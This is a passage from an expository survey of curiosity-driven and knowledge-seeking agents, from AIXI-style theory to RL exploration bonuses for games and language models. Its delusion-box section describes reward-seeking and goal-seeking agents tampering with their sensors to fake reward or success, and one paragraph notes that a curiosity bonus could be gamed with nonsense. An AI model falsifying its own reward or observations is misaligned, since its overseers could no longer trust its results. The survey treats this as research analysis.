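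The objective also conflicts with expected utility. An agent that always stays in the kitchen has a state distribution with zero entropy, and so does one that always stays in the cellar. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which room to stay in, its average distribution has an entropy of one bit. An agent that maximizes this entropy therefore prefers a lottery between the two lives to either of them. This violates the independence axiom, so no utility function over histories represents the preference. A designer can avoid the problem by measuring the spread of states within each history, because the score is then an ordinary utility and the coin toss doesn't raise it.

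Rewarding an agent for visiting varied states is also a poor substitute for rewarding it for gaining information. The agent would have to keep walking around a building it already knew perfectly. In an example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can run a test that reveals an unknown fact about how its environment works. Every policy that maximises the entropy of visited states skips the test, moves to a state chosen at random and stays there.

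Viteri and colleagues propose a different score for whole policies, based on Blackwell's idea of imitating one experiment with another. A policy scores well if the evidence it collects would let someone reproduce, with the right probabilities, what other policies would have observed. A policy that collects strictly better evidence always gets a higher score, even when there are infinitely many possible worlds. They tested short-term versions of the score on 22 small sets of worlds. In 18 sets, policies that minimised the average imitation error over three steps reproduced four-step experiments better than policies chosen to maximise a squared-error measure of information. They did equally well in two sets and worse in two. But the designer still has to decide how much each experiment matters, and they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy and environment.

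## Agents whose only utility is knowledge

Theorists have worked out how an agent would behave if it had unlimited computing power and wanted only knowledge. They start from AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI favors simpler hypotheses by giving each computable environment a prior probability of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts out about a thousand times less probable. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can earn a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the prior probabilities as weights. But no computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

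### An agent without a teacher

A high average does not guarantee that AIXI will do well in the environment it is actually in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has a 50% chance of always giving 0, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount rate of 0.9, the agent has good reason to try the second action early on. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets 0. It is now 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward, and one more try would have an expected average reward of at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action. It therefore stops trying the second action, even if that action would have given 1 from step 101 onwards.

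In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) also objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because its rewards have to come from a "teacher" who defines the task. Orseau proposed replacing the reward with a measure of knowledge that the agent calculates for itself, so nobody else has to score what it does. The new agent still has a utility function over histories.

### Three measures of knowledge

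Let w(ν) be the agent's current probability for environment ν, and let ν(*e*) be the probability of observation *e* in that environment after a given action. The agent's own prediction is the average of these, weighted by its beliefs:

ξ(*e*) = Σ w(ν) ν(*e*).

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with software for running small versions of these agents, defines three knowledge-seekers by their utilities:

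- *Square*: −ξ(*e*).
- *Shannon*: −log ξ(*e*).
- *KL*: the entropy of the agent's beliefs w before the observation, minus their entropy afterwards.

The Square and Shannon agents value observations that they thought improbable. The KL agent values becoming less uncertain about which environment is real.

The Square agent is named for its expected utility, −Σ ξ(*e*)², while the Shannon agent's expected utility is the entropy of its predictions. The two can disagree because the Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit, which leads it to favor options with improbable outcomes. Suppose one drawer is equally likely to contain a key or nothing, and a second is empty with probability 0.7 and otherwise contains one of six objects, each with probability 0.05. The Square agent slightly prefers the first drawer (−0.500 against −0.505), but the Shannon agent strongly prefers the second (1.66 bits against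 1).

We can derive a simple formula for what the KL agent expects to learn. Its expected information gain is

Σₑ ξ(*e*) Σᵥ w(ν | *e*) log [w(ν | *e*)/w(ν)].

By Bayes' rule, w(ν | *e*) = w(ν) ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*). We can therefore replace ξ(*e*) w(ν | *e*) with w(ν) ν(*e*), and the ratio inside the logarithm with ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*). This gives

Σᵥ w(ν) Σₑ ν(*e*) log [ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*)] = Σᵥ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ).

Expected information gain is thus the average KL divergence between what each hypothesis predicts and what the agent predicts overall, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The KL agent looks for actions whose outcomes its hypotheses predict differently. For the coin that lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, the formula again gives 0.53 bits, because each hypothesis diverges by that amount from the agent's overall prediction of 0.5.

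Splitting the logarithm gives a second version of the formula:

expected information gain = entropy of ξ − Σ w(ν) × entropy of ν.

The first term is the Shannon agent's expected utility. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. For the coin, they are 1 bit and 0.47 bits. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) calls the remaining randomness noise, as distinct from uncertainty. If all the hypotheses are deterministic, there is no noise, and the Shannon and KL agents expect the same utility from every action.

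### Hooked on noise

Suppose a screen shows one of 16 symbols at random at every step, and the agent knows this. The Shannon agent gets 4 bits from each symbol, for as long as it watches. The Square agent gets −0.06 each time, close to its maximum of zero. The KL agent gets nothing, because every hypothesis gives each symbol a probability of 1/16, so ν(*e*) equals ξ(*e*) and the logarithm of their ratio is zero.

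In a deterministic world, the Shannon agent can collect only a limited number of bits. Its total utility is the negative logarithm of the prior probability it gave its whole history. The true environment predicts this history with certainty, so the agent must have given the history at least as much probability as it gave the true environment. If it gave the true environment a probability of one in a million, it can collect no more than 20 bits in total, and it has to keep looking for something new to get them. The screen removes this limit by supplying 20 bits every five steps. Engineers have similarly seen trained agents get stuck in front of noisy screens.

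The KL agent is immune to noise only if its hypotheses allow for noise. If it does not know how often each symbol appears, it will watch until it has learned the frequencies. If all its hypotheses are deterministic, it will treat every symbol as evidence about a hidden pattern and keep watching, just as the Shannon agent does.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes another way to mislead an entropy-seeker, using environments that may stop without producing an observation. In its example, one action has a 10% chance of producing an observation, which would reveal which of two hypotheses is true. The other has a 50% chance of producing an observation, but it is the same under both hypotheses. The entropy calculated from these raw probabilities is 0.43 bits for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the agent chooses the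 second, which can teach it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible observations to sum to one fixes this, because the entropy becomes 1 bit for the first action and 0 for the second.

### What the theorems guarantee

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in each of them, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from its current position. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over its lifetime approaches zero.

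The Square and Shannon agents are strongly asymptotically optimal, measured by their own utilities, in every deterministic computable environment. The KL agent is asymptotically optimal even in environments with randomness. Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and Orseau's original proof covers only certain ways of weighting the future.

A knowledge-seeker can meet this kind of optimality easily. If the agent's prior has finite entropy, the information left to gain eventually shrinks towards zero, and then every policy is nearly optimal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove the more useful result that the KL agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, whereas AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the consequences of its own policy.

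Even an agent that predicts perfectly may not know which environment it is in. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can refute it, and there are similar hypotheses with later dates. The KL agent's uncertainty may therefore never reach zero.

None of these agents is computable when it considers all computable environments, but some are easier to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter ask which policies are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually converge on the right one, although nobody can tell how close it is at any moment. The Shannon and KL agents with finite lifetimes have limit-computable policies that are arbitrarily close to optimal. For exactly optimal policies, they prove only that a program could converge on them if it also had access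 to an oracle for the halting problem, which no real computer can solve. Exact optimality is harder because when two actions have almost the same value, a program that can only estimate values may keep switching between them. An approximately optimal policy can use either action.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides ran small versions of the three agents in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. One square held a dispenser that paid out 75% of the time when the agent stood on it. Each agent had 50 runs of 200 steps and planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures. With one set of hypotheses, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. With the other, it had separate beliefs about every square and had to discover the walls too. The agents visited these shares of the squares they could reach:

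| Agent | Only the dispenser unknown | Every square unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77% | 99% |
| Square | 66% | 87% |
| Shannon | 66% | 73% |

The KL agent visited the most squares in both cases, but part of its lead in the first column was accidental. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and happened to reach new squares. The Square and Shannon agents stayed at the dispenser because its irregular rewards were the only remaining noise. In the second column, finding the dispenser gave the KL agent no information about the other squares, so it deliberately kept exploring.

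Aslanides attributes the Shannon agent's poor result in the second column to its unlimited utility. The more often it visits an empty square, the less probable a payout there becomes, and the more bits it would get for seeing one. The approximate planner has trouble with such rare, large utilities.

In a separate test, Aslanides put a source of random observations next to the starting square. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched it, while the KL agent explored as usual.

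When only the dispenser's location was unknown, the Square and Shannon agents collected more reward than a reward-seeking agent with the same hypotheses and planner. The only source of noise was also the only source of reward, which gave them an advantage. But the reward-seeker should have done at least as well, and Aslanides could not explain why it didn't, even after considering a bug in the planner. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that curiosity leads to more reward than pursuing reward directly.

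### Using curiosity to earn reward

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, combines AIXI with the KL agent to make up for AIXI's lack of exploration. At every step, it calculates how much information it expects to gain by exploring up to its planning horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it behaves like the KL agent until it reaches the horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step in pursuit of reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so even a small expected gain eventually becomes enough to trigger exploration, but the explorations become rarer as the agent has less left to learn.

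BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age. A constant discount rate meets this condition. BayesExp is not strongly asymptotically optimal because it gives up reward throughout each burst of exploration, however rare the bursts are. Leike and Hutter doubt that BayesExp is limit computable, but they constructed a limit computable version that uses nearly optimal policies instead of optimal ones.

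Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, avoids the long bursts by exploring at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, define an *expedition* as a plan for gaining as much information as possible in a given number of steps. At each step, Inq may start an expedition of any length or continue one that it could have started earlier. The chance of following a particular expedition of *m* steps is

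the smaller of 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) and η × its expected information gain,

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The first limit ensures that the chances never add up to more than 1. For a three-step expedition it is 1/36, and Inq has to choose the expedition afresh at each step, so the chance of choosing it three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. An agent that lives forever can rely on such small chances, and its reward never collapses because it never commits itself to a long expedition.

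Cohen and his co-authors prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon stays bounded and its prior has finite entropy. The standard prior of 2^(−K) has infinite entropy, so they penalise complexity slightly more. There is then only a finite amount of information to gain, so as the agent learns, its expected gains shrink and so does its probability of exploring. In ten-by-ten mazes, Inq earned about as much reward as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. In twenty-by-twenty mazes, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling.

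BayesExp and Inq use expected information gain to decide when to explore, not as an end in itself. In the theorems, external reward is the only measure of their performance.

### The delusion box

An agent that can tamper with its own sensors might not need to achieve anything in the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this with a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of its environment. As part of each action, the agent gives the box a program that can replace the real observation with any observation the agent chooses. They compare four agents that value different things.

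The reward-seeker receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it thinks a box exists with probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if

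P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent with an average reward of 0.5 will start using the box once it is 67% sure the box exists, and one with an average reward of 0.9 will start once it is 91% sure. Either agent may start sooner, since the calculation assumes the worst case for using the box.

The goal-seeker gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and that utility halves with every step of delay. If three observations are enough to show success but real success takes ten actions, the agent will fake those observations when P is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker gets 1 for every correct prediction, so it will have the box show it something easy to predict, which is another route to the dark room. The reward-seeker can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact, but the goal-seeker and prediction-seeker have to give up their real observations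 of the world.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, whose utility is a version of the Square agent's, tries to make its whole history as improbable as possible under its prior. In their model, all environments are deterministic programs, so a history becomes less probable only when it rules some of them out. But whatever the agent tells the box to show is consistent with every environment that contains a box. Suppose these environments have a total prior probability of 1/8, and the true one has a probability of one in a million. Fake observations can never reduce the history's probability below 1/8, so the agent has to observe the real world to get it down to one in a million.

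This argument shows why faking observations teaches an agent nothing, but it does not prove that a knowledge-seeker would leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. This statement concerns an agent that already knows its environment when it chooses actions, although its utility still comes from the original prior. They expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way. They also conclude only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it might still use it occasionally.

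If the box could show truly random symbols, each one would make the history less probable, without limit, so the Square and Shannon agents would have a reason to use the box forever. The KL agent would have no such reason if it knew that the symbols were random. The argument therefore works best for the KL agent, which Orseau and his co-authors introduced only later.

Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeker with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its program survives, so under some simplifying assumptions its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. A knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, but it gets no utility from staying somewhere safe where it has nothing left to learn.

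### Traps

In the real world, an agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo. Orseau and colleagues show that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Cohen and colleagues later proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. These agents include BayesExp and Inq, which explore in the same way as the KL agent, so the two results seem at first to conflict.

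Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If an agent tries some plan only finitely many times, there is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which trying the plan once more would bring maximal reward for the rest of time. An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in *every* computable environment must do well in that one too, so it cannot stop trying the plan. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to carry out any such plan, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

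The theorem does not apply to a pure KL agent, because it concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal for an external reward. The KL agent ignores external reward, so the possibility of endless reward gives it no reason to try anything. It also has a reason to avoid known traps, since being caught in one would stop it from learning anything elsewhere.

The KL agent treats an *uncertain* trap differently. Suppose a lever is equally likely to do nothing or to lock the agent in an empty room forever. Pulling it yields one bit, because the agent finds out which. The agent also has a book of twenty pages, each worth half a bit. If it pulls the lever first, it expects 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits. If it reads the book first, it gets all 11, so without discounting it starts with the book. Once it has finished, pulling the lever is worth one bit and leaving it alone is worth nothing, so the agent pulls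 it despite the even chance of being trapped forever.

This also explains why BayesExp and Inq can destroy themselves even though they explore like the KL agent. They plan each exploration over a limited period. If that period is one step, they prefer the lever's one bit to the half bit from a page, and they ignore the ten bits at risk because those would come later.

The two results are therefore compatible, but no agent can both learn everything and stay safe. If pulling the lever is the only way to find out what it does, the agent must either remain ignorant or risk being locked up. The optimality theorems do not capture this tradeoff because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. Once the agent is locked in the empty room, every policy is equally good, so the agent counts as optimal.

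Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable in a dangerous world. A designer could ask for good performance on average over likely environments instead of in every possible one, but a participant in the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that this soon leads back to maximising expected utility. Cohen and colleagues' proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. However, it is only as safe as the mentor, who has to be someone who will not pull the lever.

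### What the designer still chooses

Aslanides argues that knowledge-seeking agents do not depend on arbitrary rewards, because knowledge is objective "up to a choice of model class and prior". The model class is the set of environments that the agent considers possible. Once a designer has fixed this set and the prior, the information gain from any observation can be calculated. But these two choices give the designer a great deal of control over what the agent does.

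In the maze experiments, changing the model class was enough to raise the KL agent's coverage from 77% of the squares to 99%.

An agent that considers every computable environment still needs a choice of prior. The prior probability of an environment depends on the length of its shortest program, which depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a prior probability by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter proved in another 2015 paper that, with a suitably chosen universal prior, AIXI will follow almost any given computable policy for as long as that policy keeps earning some reward. Aslanides demonstrated such a *dogmatic* prior by giving a reward-seeker a strong belief that the squares next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It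 lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the whole run, although the maze had no traps.

A KL agent would be harder to keep in that corner. Even if it were 99% sure that the next square was a trap, it would expect to gain 0.08 bits by finding out and nothing by waiting, so it would step out and discover its mistake. It would stay only if its prior led it to expect more information in the corner than outside, and that expectation could not last forever because the supply of information is finite.

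But the prior still controls what a KL agent investigates first. Suppose it can look in a cellar or an attic, each of which may contain a chest. If it gives even odds of a chest in the cellar and 99 to 1 against one in the attic, it expects to gain 1 bit from looking in the cellar and 0.08 bits from looking in the attic. Swapping the odds reverses its preference, just as a larger reward for the attic would. With unlimited time and no traps it would look in both, but an agent with a short life might never get to the second.

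The designer could therefore use the prior to steer the agent towards useful knowledge, but only by distorting its beliefs. To make a KL agent study a disease before dust, the designer might have to make it less certain about the disease, or more certain about the dust, than the evidence warrants. An ordinary utility function can express the same priority without changing the agent's beliefs.

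## Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

The theoretical knowledge-seekers need a probability for every hypothesis they consider. An agent that models the world with a neural network cannot supply these probabilities. The network calculates its predictions from thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, and each setting of the weights is a separate hypothesis. Ordinary training keeps and adjusts only one setting, so the agent has no probability distribution over hypotheses from which to calculate information gain. Engineers instead use substitutes for information gain that the agent can calculate at every step and that should be high where there is something to learn.

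### Prediction error and learning progress

The simplest substitute is the error of a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1990. If *s* is the current observation, *a* the action and *s′* the next observation, a common version is

r = ‖f(*s*, *a*) − *s′*‖²,

where f(*s*, *a*) is the prediction and the double bars stand for distance. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, treat this squared error as the surprisal of the observation, which is correct up to constants if the model always expects the same amount of Gaussian noise. Prediction error therefore tracks information content. It departs from information gain when outcomes are random, and also when the network is too small or too poorly trained to predict something regular.

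Camera images make the problem worse, because most of what changes in them has nothing to do with the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose positions nobody could predict pixel by pixel. They train another network to work out which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. To do this, the network reduces each observation to a list of features φ(*s*), and training gives it no reason to keep details that reveal nothing about the action. The reward is the error in predicting the features:

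r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(*s′*) − φ(*s′*)‖²,

where φ̂(*s′*) is the prediction and η sets the scale. The leaves now earn nothing. However, the features may also omit something important that the agent cannot immediately affect.

Pathak and colleagues tested the curiosity bonus in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*, where the agent received +1 only for finding a vest about 270 steps away. An agent without the bonus never found the vest, while an agent with it learned to find the vest every time, even when white noise covered 40% of the picture. The noise severely hampered an agent whose bonus was computed from raw pixels.

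In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding *learning progress*, the improvement in the model's predictions:

r = error before training on the observation − error after training on it.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) generalises this to the number of bits that learning saves in describing everything the agent has observed. Newton's law of gravity saves many bits because one short formula helps describe every falling object. An agent rewarded for such savings soon gets nothing from a dark room, which it can already describe briefly, or from white noise, which it can never learn to describe more briefly.

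Learning progress is closer to information gain but not equal to it. The earlier coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. If the first toss is heads, a Bayesian's probability for heads rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Describing that same toss with the updated probability takes 0.29 bits instead of 1, so the learning progress is 0.71 bits, while the information gain is 0.53 bits.

A neural network can also seem to make progress on pure noise. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.5 for a fair coin, the coin lands heads, and the network raises the probability to 0.55. Its error on that toss has fallen by 0.05, although it won't predict the next toss any better. Conversely, the agent gets no reward for a regularity that the network needs many updates to start learning.

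### Approximating the agent's beliefs

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate information gain directly. Their world model stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight instead of a single value, so it represents a distribution *q* over possible networks. The agent's total reward is

r = task reward + η KL(*q* after the observation ‖ *q* before it).

Treating the weights as independent and Gaussian makes it possible to calculate the information gain by adding up a simple formula for each weight. For example, a weight whose standard deviation halves while its mean stays the same contributes 0.32 nats.

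This approximates information gain about the weights, which is not quite the same as information gain about the world. Different weights can produce identical predictions, so the agent can earn a reward for changes that don't affect its predictions. Treating the weights as independent adds further error. Houthooft and colleagues also show that Schmidhuber's compression progress equals the KL divergence between the old and new beliefs, with the old beliefs first, if the beliefs are approximated perfectly. In their experiments, they found no significant difference between putting the old beliefs first and putting the new beliefs first. The two divergences are nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly.

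In one test of VIME, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to escape from a valley and received a reward only for getting out. VIME usually succeeded in this and two similar tasks, while agents that explored by adding random noise to the controls almost never did, and a prediction-error bonus did little better than noise. In Pathak's *Doom* maze, VIME's average score was 46%, against 100% for prediction error in feature space, but the two agents used different learning algorithms, so the gap may not be due to the rewards.

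Another way to represent uncertainty is to train several networks on different samples of the same data. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, treat each network as an equally probable hypothesis. The expected information gain is then

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions,

as for the KL agent.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use networks that each output a single prediction instead of a distribution. Their reward is the variance of the *k* predictions around their average f̄:

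r = (1/*k*) Σ ‖fᵢ(*s*, *a*) − f̄(*s*, *a*)‖².

When an outcome is random, every network eventually learns to predict the average outcome. The networks' predictions then match, so the reward disappears even though their errors remain large.

Variance differs from information gain because it ignores how noisy the observation will be. Suppose two networks predict temperatures of 20 and 21 degrees. The variance of their predictions is 0.25 whichever thermometer is used, but one accurate to a tenth of a degree would show which network is right, while one that is often wrong by ten degrees would reveal almost nothing. Both measures of disagreement also fail if all the networks make the same mistake, since the agent then has no reason to look where they are wrong.

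Disagreement has the advantage that the agent can calculate it before acting and plan accordingly. Shyam and colleagues tested this in a chain of 50 states, with the left and right controls swapped in about half of them. Their agent tried every move within about 15 episodes, whereas agents that reacted to novelty only after finding it had tried 40% of the moves after 60 episodes. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used disagreement to train a policy for a real robot arm, which touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements.

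### Novelty from a random network

*Random network distillation* does not predict the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give one network random weights and never train it. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on the observations that the agent encounters. The reward is the remaining error,

r = ‖ĝ(*s′*) − g(*s′*)‖²,

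where g is the random network and ĝ the trained one. The output of g means nothing, but ĝ is accurate only on observations similar to those in its training data, so its error measures how unfamiliar an observation is.

Because g always gives the same output for the same picture, an agent familiar with both faces of a coin gets no reward for tossing it. This stops the agent from being rewarded for some kinds of randomness, but it also means the agent gets no reward for learning the coin's bias. The agent can still earn a reward for seeing new wallpaper that changes none of its expectations, and it can keep earning rewards from television static if it never sees the same pattern twice.

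### Playing without a score

Burda's large-scale study trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents received neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. They outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games when they used features from a network that infers actions, and in 70% when they used features from an untrained random network. One agent reached 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When curiosity-driven agents played both sides of *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down.

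Beating a random player is a weak test, and the curious agents failed it in some games, such as *Ice Hockey*. They succeeded in others because surviving and scoring points also showed them something new. Dying sends the player back to the beginning, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so it has to survive to see anything new. In *Breakout*, each brick the ball destroys earns points and makes the pattern of remaining bricks less familiar, while losing the last life restores the original wall. Game designers want to keep people interested, so they put new scenes behind obstacles and award points for getting past them.

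Novelty and progress therefore coincide because someone designed the game that way. An office isn't designed that way, so a robot there might find more novelty in emptying the filing cabinets than in tidying them. Even leaving in the end-of-game signal would have given the agents a large hint, since a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to play *Breakout* well.

Obstacles can also stop a curious agent. In the 2017 experiments, Pathak's agent completed over 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game, and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It then reached a pit that it could cross only with a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. It always fell in, so it never got any evidence that there was something to see beyond the pit.

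### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test of exploration has been the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, even for a perfect player. Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with a prediction-error bonus and with the game's score alone, using the same learning algorithm for all three:

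| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Score plus random-network bonus | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Score alone | 2,497 |
| Score plus prediction-error bonus | 400 |

The prediction-error agent did badly because the experimenters had made the game sometimes repeat the previous action. An agent in a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next, so this agent learned to go back and forth between two rooms. The random-network agent received little reward for doing this once both rooms were familiar. In one long run, it visited all 24 rooms and completed the level.

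The agent rarely completed the level because the last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key can be used only once. To reach the last room, the agent has to save two keys instead of using them on nearer doors for immediate points. The bonus for unfamiliar sights was too small to make saving the keys worthwhile.

These scores overstate how much curiosity helps in general. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses with a different learning algorithm, Rainbow. The newer bonuses did not significantly improve results on *Montezuma's Revenge* or other hard games, and bonuses sometimes lowered scores in games where exploration was easy. Since Burda's comparison also held the algorithm fixed, the benefit probably depends heavily on the learner and the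 amount of training. Most of Burda's agents trained on nearly two billion frames.

### The noisy television

Researchers had long used a television showing static as a thought experiment about why noise captures agents that seek surprise. Burda's large-scale study tested this by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random picture. Agents took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although some eventually succeeded. The features that had filtered out white noise in *Doom* could not filter out this television, because the agent's own action changed the picture. In a similar maze, agents rewarded for disagreement coped better.

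Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several rewards in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always displayed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the other half displayed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how accurately each agent's world model predicted the learnable half:

| Reward | Remaining error |
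|---|---|
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Random network, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (the agent moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Random network, applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

Four of the curiosity rewards performed worse than random movement. The small, open grid favors random movement, which easily reaches the learnable half, but the order of the results is still informative. The random-network reward worked when applied to positions, which become familiar, but failed when applied to pixels, which never become familiar.

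Bhaskara and Wang's own reward starts from the improvement in the model's predictions for *everything* the agent has visited. Adding up these improvements over all of training cancels the intermediate errors and leaves, for each visit, the error at the time minus the error that the fully trained model would make. Nobody knows that final error in advance, so another network, the *critic*, estimates it from the errors that remain after each update. For the random patterns, both the error and the estimate settle near 7.07, so the reward is close to zero. The critic has an easier task than the world model because it only has to learn how predictable each cell is, and it came within 5% of the correct noise level after 400 steps. The resulting reward measures how much the agent has left to learn about a cell, rather than how much it will learn on the next visit.

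Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to improve learning progress instead. It predicts the error that the *previous* version of the world model would be expected to make, and the reward is

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that one is zero exactly when the other is. It calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem doesn't rule out one observation having a higher reward than another while providing less information.

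They tested the method in the valley with the car, adding an action that replaced the observation with random numbers. This distraction reduced the share of situations that their agent explored from 77% to 67%. The share fell from 91% to 61% for an agent rewarded for disagreement, and from 91% to 13% for one rewarded for prediction error in feature space. Their reward was therefore the most robust to noise, but without noise their agent explored less than the other two. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent with a reward based on learned temporal features visited every cell of a much larger grid despite a noisy region, so rewarding learning progress is not the only way to deal with noise.

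### Curiosity in language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems faces a difficulty similar to that of an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the reward usually depends only on the final answer, and that an early mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning.

The curiosity bonus in *CDE* (2025) is the average surprisal of the model's own response. For a response of *T* tokens (words or parts of words) to a question *q*, it is

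B = −(1/*T*) Σ log π(*oₜ* | *q*, earlier tokens),

where π is the probability that the model gave to each token *oₜ*. This rewards the model for trying unusual answers, but it is information content, not information gain. The model produced the words itself, so their improbability does not measure anything it has learned about the problem. Without a limit, it could collect the bonus by writing improbable nonsense. *CDE* therefore caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward, which means that an answer with a task reward of zero gets no bonus at all. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly rewards improbable steps of reasoning, with a penalty that prevents a few very improbable tokens from dominating the result.

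The rewards developed for games are awkward to use here because they require additional networks, according to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025). It instead adapts a bonus from simpler learning problems to the model's internal representation of a response, a list of numbers φ. In its standard form, this *elliptic bonus* is

b = φᵀ (λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ φ,

where the φᵢ represent earlier responses, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when a response differs from earlier ones in a direction that few of them explored. It also has a direct connection to information gain. If the unknown quantity were a linear function of φ with Gaussian noise and a suitable prior, observing it would yield exactly ½ log(1 + *b*) nats. Real problems are unlikely to be so simple, and none of these bonuses measures whether a response brings the model closer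 to the right answer, which would require a reward that uses a known answer.

### How much curiosity to add

Most systems combine the two kinds of reward as

r = task reward + β × curiosity bonus,

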